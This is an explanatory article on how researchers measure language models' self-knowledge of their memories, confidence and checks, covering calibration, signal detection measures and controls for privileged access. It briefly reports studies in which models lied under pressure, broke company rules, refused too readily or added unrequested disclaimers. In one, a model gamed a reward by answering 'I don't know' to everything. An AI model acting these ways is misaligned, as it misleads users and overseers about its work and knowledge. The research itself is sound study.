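# Meta-cognition tests in language models: measuring what a system knows about its own memories and validation schemas

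## Memories, validation schemas and claims about them

Metacognition tests for language models measure how accurately an AI system can judge its own memory, its own answers and the checks it applies to both. The vocabulary comes from the psychology of human memory, and researchers have applied it to language models mostly since 2023. The interest is partly practical, because people now give long-running work to software agents that keep records for weeks. Such an agent will eventually tell its user "I have no record of that", and the tests are meant to show how far to rely on such statements.

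Imagine an agent that looks after somebody's calendar. On Monday the user mentions a hike on Saturday, and the agent saves it. On Wednesday the user cancels. On Friday the user asks what to pack, and the agent, having found the plan and missed the cancellation, recommends boots. (Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, use a cancelled hike of this sort to introduce an experiment on memory stores.) Before answering, the agent could have run through some questions about itself:

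- Do I have a record of this hike?
- Is the record still valid?
- Where did it come from?
- If the record were wrong, would my checks have caught the error?

None of these is about hiking. Each has a right answer that an engineer with access to the database and the code could find, which makes a test possible.

### How a language model produces text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t). A token is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a paragraph takes a few hundred rounds.

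Each round involves a lot of arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design, the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The numbers for the word "bank" therefore differ between a sentence about withdrawing money and one about a swimmer by a river. These intermediate numbers, the model's *activations*, are computed anew for every input, while the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same.

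A language model generates "I'm not sure about Saturday" the same way it generates "Saturday", one token at a time. It has no separate channel for statements about itself. If the model has some momentary state for such statements to describe, that state would have to be in its activations.

A model on its own also keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function from a prompt to an answer, f(p) → a. A chatbot seems to remember the last message because the software around the model pastes the earlier conversation into each new prompt. They call this software the harness and define an agent as a model plus a harness. So when the calendar agent "remembers" Monday, much of the remembering happens in the harness, and it isn't obvious whose self-knowledge a test of the agent measures. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting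 in systems that engineers call "self-reflective".

### Weights, conversation and external store

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares agent memory with the brain's, divides a language model's memory into parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the conversation) and explicit external memory (the external store). A memory of a hike could be in any of the three.

The weights hold what the model learned in training, which includes a good deal about boots and blisters and almost certainly nothing about this user's plan for Saturday. An engineer could add the plan by training the model further on each new message, but van Duijn and colleagues judge that too slow for most applications. Nobody can look up whether the weights contain information on a given topic, so a model's claim to know or not to know something is hard to check except by asking it a question on that topic.

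The conversation is the text in the model's current input, including instructions and any documents the harness has added. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) explains that the model encodes this text into activations, which it can use when processing later tokens, without changing its weights. Input space is limited, so harnesses often replace older messages with summaries that leave out details. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of an agent with 50 exchanges a day. After a week, its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of summary, and a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly is the kind of detail likely to have been lost. These figures are illustrative, but Du adds that deployed assistants have shown the same fault. If Wednesday's cancellation is lost this way, a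 model that says "I see no cancellation in our conversation" describes its current input correctly but is wrong about what the user said.

The external store is a database that the agent writes to and reads from. Du puts the arrangement into two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t the model π chooses an action a_t based on the current input x_t, the current goals g_t and whatever the reading procedure R returns from the memory M_t. Then U updates the memory, using the input, the action, the feedback o_t from the environment and any reward r_t. Du stresses that in a well-designed system U merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as appending them. One bad write can spoil many later steps, and recalling out-of-date information can be worse than recalling nothing, as in the boots example.

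In the first equation, M_t appears only inside R, so the model has no direct access to the store. It sees records only after the harness has fetched them and added them to the conversation. To answer "do I have a record of this?", the model can use what R returned or a description of the store supplied by the harness. Without either, it has to guess. It is even harder for the model to tell where a record came from. Some systems use fixed rules to decide what to save and what to expire, while others let the model decide by calling a tool. In both cases, a record's origin is lost unless it was saved too.

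### Metacognition, monitoring and control

Psychologists studied a version of the first question long before there were agents. In 1965 Josef Hart tested people on names and facts they momentarily could not recall and found that their feeling of knowing reliably indicated whether they could remember them. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) recounts that in the following decade the child psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" by analogy with "metalanguage". He defined metamemory as "the individual's knowledge and awareness of his memory".

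Most work on language models borrows a later framework from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as recalling a name. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level, but not the reverse. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level, and *control* is the flow back down, which the meta-level uses to start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells you nothing about the other end, so a system that controls without monitoring gets no information about the object-level.

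*Metacognition* is a system's monitoring of its own cognitive processes and its use of that monitoring to control them. The calendar agent is monitoring when it judges that its record of the hike may be stale, and it uses that judgment for control when it looks for a cancellation or holds back the packing list.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, starts from the premise that what an agent says about a record can differ from how it uses that record. An agent might rate the hike record as doubtful and then answer from it anyway. Another might end every message with "please check that this is current". The second agent looks more careful, but its warning carries no information because it attaches the same one to good and bad records.

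*Metamemory* is monitoring and control applied to memory. Nelson and Narens classify the monitoring judgments by their timing and subject. People make ease-of-learning judgments before study. Judgments of learning predict later recall of items that a person can recall now. Feeling-of-knowing judgments concern items that the person can't recall now, and confidence judgments concern answers already given. The first three kinds correlate only modestly with one another in people, so "good metamemory" is probably not a single ability, and there is little reason to expect it to be one in a machine.

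The feeling of knowing is the closest human counterpart to an agent's judgment of whether it has a record of something. People can often judge whether they could recall an answer faster than they can recall it, as when a quiz contestant buzzes before retrieving the answer. Nelson and Narens conclude that people use a quick preliminary judgment to decide whether a search is worth starting. An agent that could make this judgment about its memory store could use it to decide when to search for a cancellation.

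Human monitoring is not a high standard for machines. Students in one study by Nelson and Narens were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Partly for this reason, Nelson and Narens treat what people report about their own minds as data to be explained. They want psychologists to study introspection as a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts, instead of taking it at face value. The same approach works for a *self-report* by a language model (any statement it produces about its own knowledge, states, checks or behaviour), and it doesn't require a view on whether the model has an inner life.

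Philosophers disagree about what counts as metacognition. Proust describes one camp that counts uncertainty as metacognitive only if the creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. The other camp accepts feelings that guide behaviour without any belief about one's own mind, and can point to 20-month-old children who turn to a caregiver for help when they can't remember where a toy is. The definition above allows both views. The wording of a language model's answers can't settle the further question of whether it contains an internal state that represents another of its states.

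### Validation schemas

The hike agent's last question was about its checks. A *validation schema* is the set of rules, rubric or learned standard that a system uses to decide whether a record or an output is acceptable. The term has no settled meaning in research on machine metacognition. Programmers mostly use it for code that checks the format of data, but its meaning here is broader.

Validation schemas written as code are the easy case because their rules are *explicit*, meaning that anyone can read them and work out what they will miss. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine language models, includes a schema that rejects an output if the stated number of entities differs from the number listed, or if a confidence score of 0.6 carries the label "high". These rules test whether the output is internally consistent, so five invented entities with a count of five would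 satisfy the counting rule.

A written rubric is explicit too, but something has to apply it. In *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory, a language model receives a question, a response, one criterion and an inventory of the stored memories, and judges whether the response reflects the inventory accurately. The instructions tell the model not to penalise faithful paraphrase, but leave it to decide what counts as faithful. To decide, the model uses an *implicit* schema, an unwritten standard it acquired in training.

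Many systems chain a check in code with a language-model judge. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a simulator of software services that first uses code to check each simulated reply against a documented format. If the request reads data, the simulator then passes the reply to a separate language-model judge. If the request writes data, it accepts the reply on format alone, since such replies are usually bare acknowledgements. The division between the two kinds of check isn't always this clear, and somebody has to decide which checks need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines 73 checks from a deployed credit agent and classes 24 of them as needing it.

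In the hike example, a rule requiring a real date in the date field accepts the cancelled plan. A rule that searches for a later cancellation rejects it, provided the harness saved the cancellation in a form the rule can match. The harness could instead ask the model whether the record looks current.

The question "Would my checks have caught the error?" means something different for explicit code than for a model's judgment. An engineer can test explicit code by planting a stale record and running the code to see whether it flags the record. For a model's judgment, the answer is the share of many planted errors that the model catches, which may change with the wording of the prompt.

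### Claims about the hike and claims about the record

"The hike is on Saturday" is a *first-order* claim about the world, which the user can confirm or deny. "My record of the hike may be out of date" is a *second-order* claim about something the agent holds, and checking it requires looking at the record and its history. "My checks would miss this kind of error" is also second-order, because it is about the agent's validation schema.

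A first-order claim can easily be false while a claim about the record is true. After Wednesday's cancellation, the first-order claim is false, but "my record has the hike on Saturday" is still true. An agent could also get the first-order claim right by luck if it had lost both the plan and the cancellation and guessed that the weekend was free. Scoring only the final answer would credit that agent with a good memory.

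Some second-order claims are so easy to make that testing them is of little use. "My memory may be out of date" is true of nearly every agent at nearly every moment, and a model can produce it just from having read many similar sentences. "My record of the hike is out of date, and my record of the dentist's appointment is not" is a better claim to test because it could be wrong.

### What different studies call metacognition

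In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research on language models and found no clear definition of metacognition and no consensus on how to use the term. They report that it often means only that a model reviews and revises its own output, which fits the psychological concept loosely. Explicit definitions also differ. Li and colleagues define metacognition as the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, while Lv and colleagues define "metacognitive reasoning" as assessing whether a model knows something. Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection" mostly concerns control. It means maintaining performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and it requires observable signs that the strategy changed. By contrast, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, an overview for psychologists,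 defines metacognition as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance, but does not include control.

Liu and colleagues respond by including all of it, which is reasonable for a survey but less helpful for interpreting a single result. Van Duijn and colleagues ask of every finding what the system monitors, how the researchers know, and whether the system then uses the result, and the answers can reverse the conclusion drawn from a finding. Lu and colleagues, also covered in the survey, use "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. An agent that is certain on Friday about the cancelled hike has high metacognitive confidence in that sense, but it would fail any test that compares its confidence with the facts.

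## How a claim to self-knowledge becomes a score

To score a claim such as a calendar agent's "my record of the hike is out of date", a researcher needs the record's true status, the agent's judgment of it, and a statistic that relates the two over many records. The true status could come from an engineer's log of plans the user later cancelled. The judgment could be a label, such as "current" or "probably stale", or a percentage. A single match is very weak evidence of self-knowledge, because an agent that calls every record stale would also be right about the hike.

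Most of the research uses factual questions, where the fact being judged is whether the model's answer was right, and the judgment is the model's confidence in that answer. These questions are easy to mark, but it is also easy to make mistakes in marking them. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, put 8,000 of them to four small open models from around 2024. Early versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the marking program often rejected a correct answer if it came inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better marking of the same answers, and with the confidence data unchanged, the model whose confidence had looked most informative dropped to third of four, and the relationship with accuracy disappeared on one of the two question sets.

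### Calibration and sensitivity

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A says "70% sure" every time. Its calibration is perfect, and it is no help to anyone who wants to know which 30 answers to throw out. System B says only "sure" or "not sure":

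| System B | "Sure" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (70) | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answers (30) | 9 | 21 |

The *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. For System A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. System B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In 60 × 21 = 1,260 of them the right answer is "sure" and the wrong one "not sure", in 10 × 9 = 90 it is the other way round, and the remaining 750 are ties. That gives (1,260 + 375) / 2,100 = 0.78. With only two levels of confidence, the AUROC is also the average of the share of right answers marked "sure" and the share of wrong answers marked "not sure", which is (0.857 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.78. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* gives the same figure for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on multiple-choice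 questions.

The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma*, long popular in memory research, uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties:

gamma = (60 × 21 − 10 × 9) / (60 × 21 + 10 × 9) = 0.87

It comes out higher than the AUROC because it drops the 750 pairs on which System B's judgment was no help.

System B's calibration can't be measured, because it gives no percentages. An engineer could supply some by reading "sure" as 87% and "not sure" as 32%, the shares of right answers in the two groups, and System B would then also be perfectly calibrated. Relabelling can't make System A more sensitive, because all its answers carry the same label. This is a good reason to care more about sensitivity, but calibration still matters to a user who takes the numbers at face value. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of somebody who is 100% confident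 in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. This person's sensitivity is perfect, but anyone who acts on the 99% answers will be badly misled.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose the calendar agent has to sort its records into current and stale. Signal detection theory assumes that each record produces some internal evidence, a number x that tends to be higher for stale records. The values of x for current records form one bell curve and those for stale records form another of the same width. The agent answers "stale" whenever x is above a cutoff, called the criterion c. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"):

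d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In signal detection theory, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of stale records that the agent calls stale, the false-alarm rate is the share of current records that it calls stale, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An agent with rates of 84% and 16% has a d′ of about 2. If it becomes more cautious about calling records stale, both rates change but d′ does not. d′ therefore measures how well the agent can tell the two kinds of record apart, separately from how readily it says "stale".

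An ideal observer is more confident the farther x is from the cutoff. This also explains why raw sensitivity rises when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, ask the reader to imagine someone who performs at chance. Their right answers are flukes, so nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones. As the two curves move apart, right answers fall farther from the cutoff while errors stay close to it. With a cutoff halfway between the curves, an ideal observer has an AUROC of about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. The difference comes entirely from the easier task, because the observer uses its evidence perfectly in both cases.

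*Meta-d′* corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the *M-ratio*, meta-d′/d′, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. If an agent has a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence that was available for the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 if the system gets more information between answering and rating.

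Servajean and Servajean measured d′, AUROC and M-ratio for three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 sentences per task, the M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had similar M-ratios on all three tasks, while their AUROCs rose and fell with d′. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging speech against writing. The M-ratio is the better measure for comparing how well models monitor themselves, but AUROC is more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, where it doesn't matter why the confidence is informative.

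The same theory can measure control. Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the criterion moved away from the risky answer, and GPT-5's moved clearly on every task. Switching some answers at random would also avoid the risky answer, but it would lower d′, which showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. So the models mostly seem to have given up the risky answer where their evidence for it was weak, as a model with good control would.

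The M-ratio has one large drawback for work on language models, which is that it needs a choice between two answers. "Which city does this singer come from?" has no such choice behind it, so there is no ordinary d′ to divide by. Researchers can force the calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. But then, as Cacioli points out, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table and their ratio stays near 1 almost regardless of the model. Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and replaced it with a measure from information theory:

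I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. System B scores 0.24. Cacioli's four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of trivia questions, and the most accurate model scored lowest.

### What the scores hide

Response bias is a system's tendency to say "sure" more or less readily, whatever it knows. Suppose System C also gets 70 of 100 right and says "sure" 99 times, and its one "not sure" is for a wrong answer. Its AUROC is 0.52, but its gamma is a perfect 1 because the only pairs that aren't ties involve that one answer.

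In theory the AUROC is free of this problem, which is partly why Fleming and Lau recommend it over gamma. Rahnev (2025), however, tested 17 measures on data from human volunteers in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and concluded that none is perfect. Rahnev recoded the volunteers' ratings to make them look more or less confident overall. Higher confidence raised the AUROC by about half a standard deviation, lowered gamma by slightly more, and changed the M-ratio about half as much as the AUROC. Rahnev also confirmed that meta-d′, AUROC and gamma all rise by more than two standard deviations from the hardest tasks to the easiest, while the M-ratio falls slightly.

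When a system answers every question correctly, it has no wrong answers to compare with its right ones, so gamma becomes 0/0 and the AUROC has no pairs to count. Near-perfect accuracy allows the scores to be computed, but they depend on very few wrong answers. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right, a changed judgment on one of its three errors moves the false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points. Strong models have this problem on easy question sets, so a test of their self-knowledge has to include questions they get wrong.

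These measures are less reliable with small samples. Rahnev computed each measure twice for the same people, once from odd-numbered trials and once from even-numbered ones. The two results correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials, but at only 0.42 with 50. Results from different days agreed less well, and even with 400 trials the M-ratio had a reliability of only 0.42 from one day to another. A language model can answer 10,000 questions in an afternoon, so small samples are mostly a problem for tests that take a lot of work to build, such as those in which an agent works through a few dozen planted records.

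A model can state its confidence in words, or a researcher can read it from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. One reason may be that models tend to give round numbers. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai that more than 78% of answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) elicited confidence from models of the GPT-4 generation in six ways, including asking outright, asking after step-by-step reasoning and giving misleading hints. The measured metacognitive ability depended on the method. A score therefore describes a model as tested with a particular method, and studies that use different methods aren't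 directly comparable.

### Asking for the answer and asking whether the model knows it

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used two prompts for each trivia question. One told the model to answer in keywords. The other began "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and told the model to reply "Yes" only if it knew and was sure, and "No" otherwise. The prompts went into separate conversations so the model could not see its answer and then defend it, which makes the judgment closer to a feeling of knowing than to confidence in an answer already given.

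The main score was *type 2 d′*. It is calculated like d′, but the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model output "Yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it did. System B would score 1.59 if "sure" counted as "Yes". Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as low and 1.0 as moderate.

| Model | Right answers | Said "Yes" | Raw agreement | Type 2 d′ |
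|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 91% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 54% | 53% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 42% | 38% | 69% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 51% | 51% | 70% | 1.02 |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% | 19% | 53% | 0.04 |
| Gemma3 4B, fine-tuned | 56% | 53% | 68% | 0.92 |

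The first three are commercial models from late 2025, about a year behind the current frontier. The others are small open models from 2024 and early 2025. Raw agreement, the share of questions on which "Yes" went with a right answer or "No" with a wrong one, is misleading. Gemini has the highest raw agreement of the commercial models but the lowest type 2 d′. Its published rates imply it said "Yes" to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. All three commercial models would have had higher raw agreement if they had said "Yes" every time.

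Ordinary training adjusts a model on one output at a time, which makes it awkward to train two outputs from separate conversations to match. So Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and gave each copy 256 questions. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for a "Yes" or "No" that matched the result. They then moved the original weights towards the copies that had done best, and repeated this 750 times. The point for right answers was necessary, because when they rewarded only the match, with the same settings, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

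Type 2 d′ rose in every model they trained, but the gain in the 3B model (3 billion weights) is harder to interpret because that model also became much more accurate and much more likely to say "Yes". Sensitivity tends to rise with accuracy, and a bias toward "Yes" can also affect type 2 d′. Fleming and Lau warn that the measure assumes two bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and that this assumption usually fails.

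The 1.5B model is the cleaner case, since its accuracy fell by a point while its type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. Its AUROC, which Park and colleagues computed from the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens, rose less dramatically, from 0.67 to 0.75. Under the equal-width assumption, an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, so the original model probably had a good deal of information about its own correctness that its "Yes" and "No" answers did not reflect. One effect of the training seems to have been to get that information into the answers.

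The gains carried over to other settings. When a single prompt allowed "I don't know", the 3B model's choice to answer or abstain matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%, although it had never trained on that format. Scores also rose on three other question sets and on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, though the 1.5B model's score in Chinese only reached 0.29. In another experiment, the researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then ran the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. They take this as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge, though it may also just recognize questions it has trained on.

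Park and colleagues also tried two existing training methods with related aims. One, designed to improve calibration, cut the 3B model's calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised its type 2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. The other, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, did very well on its own measure but lowered type 2 d′ from 0.44 to −0.24, which is worse than chance. Better calibration or better refusals therefore don't show that a model is better at telling which of its answers are right.

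### How the system got there

None of these scores depends on how a system arrives at its judgments. System B might say "not sure" because some internal signal was weak, or because the question was about an obscure century and it usually gets such questions wrong. Its table would be 60, 10, 9 and 21 in either case. Servajean and Servajean therefore make no claim about whether their models monitor themselves or only imitate people who do, and Cacioli writes that a high score does not imply that a model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense.

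For a user who only wants to know which answers to check, it may not matter whether a model is drawing on knowledge of its own memory or on a general rule about which questions are hard, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. When they don't, a rule that flags questions about obscure centuries will miss a mistake about last week and flag a correct answer about a part of the ninth century that the model happens to know well. To tell which kind of system they have, researchers need to know how much of its score an outsider could match by reading the questions alone.

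## Retrieval and pattern completion as rival explanations

A sceptic can accept that a model's self-reports are often accurate and still doubt that the model monitors anything. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training text is full of people and AI systems describing what they forget, get wrong and don't know.
2. A model can reproduce such descriptions, since training teaches it to reproduce text.
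3. So a correct and fluent self-description is no evidence of self-monitoring.

The claim about training text is hard to dispute for general statements, since thousands of documents must mention that chatbots make up sources. Developers also supply facts about particular models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies itself as GPT-4o, probably because its training data or prompt contains the name. But no training document mentions the hike that a calendar agent's user cancelled on Wednesday, and few if any list which ninth-century abbots a particular model can name.

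There is good evidence that models can produce coherent self-descriptions that have little to do with how they act. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about AI assistant behaviors such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were stable and fell into five traits that passed the usual checks of internal reliability. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits, the self-descriptions correlated with the ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models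 this could also be chance.

The conclusion is still too strong. How much a report counts as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(report | the model monitors itself) / P(report | it doesn't)

A language model is about as likely to say "my memory may be out of date" whether or not it monitors its own memory, so fluent statements like this are not evidence of self-monitoring. Correctly sorting 100 of its own records into stale and current ones is different, because an agent can't do that by reciting sentences about AI unless the records contain cues to the answer. Even then, accuracy is evidence of self-monitoring only if a system without it would have been less accurate, and most of the difficulty is in finding out how well such a system would do.

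### Four routes to a correct self-report

Suppose somebody asks a model whether it can name the abbot of a small monastery in the year 840. The model outputs "No", and this is correct, because if the user insists on a name it gives a wrong one. It could have arrived at "No" in at least four ways:

- By *recall*: its training text contained statements that language models are bad at obscure medieval history, and it repeats them.
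- By *inference*: the question has features that usually go with failure, such as an early date and a small place.
- By *simulation*: it internally computes the answer it would give, and "No" depends on what that answer looks like.
- By *monitoring*: some internal state indicates that retrieval has failed, and "No" depends on that state.

People who dismiss self-reports as retrieval or pattern completion usually mean recall or inference. Simulation is harder than either to distinguish from monitoring, because a simulated answer is also something inside the model.

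The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people, too, judge their own learning from cues. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw on his work to warn that apparent insight into one's own memory can come from something as shallow as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. They also cite Nisbett and Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Many human judgments would fail a test of self-knowledge that accepted only direct access to a memory trace.

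A cue can be private, though. The abbot's name is familiar to a historian of that monastery and to almost nobody else. An outsider who reads the question can estimate how familiar the name is to most people, but not to this historian. So a judgment based on cues may still contain self-knowledge if an outsider lacks some of those cues.

### Privileged access and its controls

A self-report shows *privileged access* when it depends on information from the model's internal states that the input alone could not supply. Under Binder and colleagues' test, a model has introspective access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, proposed by Song and colleagues, which requires the model to be more reliable than any process a third party could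 use with the same amount of computation or less.

Researchers have three main controls for distinguishing retrieval from pattern completion. An *input-only baseline* is a simple predictor that uses the question but not the model's internal states. In a *generic-subject control*, researchers ask the same question about AI systems in general. In the third control, another model predicts the answers of the model under test.

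| Route | Input-only baseline | Generic question | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Can match it | Can match it | Can match it, unless the stored statements are about this model |
| Inference | Can match it | Can match it | Can match it |
| Simulation | Falls short if the answer is hard to guess | Falls short if models answer differently | Falls short if models answer differently |
| Monitoring | Falls short if the state is hard to guess | Falls short if models' states differ | Falls short if models' states differ |

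None of these controls can distinguish simulation from monitoring. They can also miss real self-knowledge when the models are very similar, because another model can then do well just by treating the target as similar to itself.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why the baseline has to be a good one, using a model that passes text through the same layers several times. A probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations) was applied to the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the same text gave 0.515, barely better than chance, so the activations seemed to hold a lot of information that the text did not. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text much better than the surface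 features did, and across questions the activations did not beat it. The signal that survived this comparison separated two answers to the same question, where the difficulty of the question can't help.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about predicting when a model will make something up. Much of the reported success came from cues in the questions, and the model's own contribution was substantially smaller once the researchers controlled for those cues.

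Comparisons between models can mislead in a different way, because one model may just be a better predictor. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, to predict which exam questions each of them had answered correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. If Llama had a private signal, the signal was too weak to make up for Llama's weaker predictions overall. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns of the opposite mistake, in which a model looks good at predicting itself merely because it and the comparison model had different training. The remedy is to compare nearly identical models.

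### Asking about itself and asking about AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the largest test with a generic-subject control. It compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The 12 model entries, from six labs, were six small and mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested both with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar call these three frontier models, though stronger ones have come out since.

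One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each exam subject. A model with self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it gives way most. Llama-3.3-70B, given only a description of the test, predicted 0% for every subject. That is no help in ranking them, so it scored zero. Blandfort and Pawar computed such a correlation for each model and evaluation and averaged them:

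| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking about the model itself instead of AI in general did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be noise, so the generic question isn't clearly better, but the sceptic only has to show that it is as good.

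The +0.35 is a less fair comparison than it looks, because averaging the predictions of several models cancels some of their individual errors, and the model under test doesn't get that benefit. In a cleaner test, which used one model's predictions at a time, the predictions correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

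These low numbers would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing model-specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The share was only about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model finds hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there is uninteresting. It was about 0.97 for whether an agent sticks to a policy, yet self-predictions correlated with behaviour at no more than +0.22. But the models in those tests saw only the opening of each task, and it may be hard for anyone to forecast a long interaction from its first message.

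A little model-specific signal may remain. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the average behaviour of other models could predict, the self-predictions based on exact items still correlated with behaviour at +0.12. They don't call this self-knowledge, since a model might also produce this correlation by reading the items differently from the other models.

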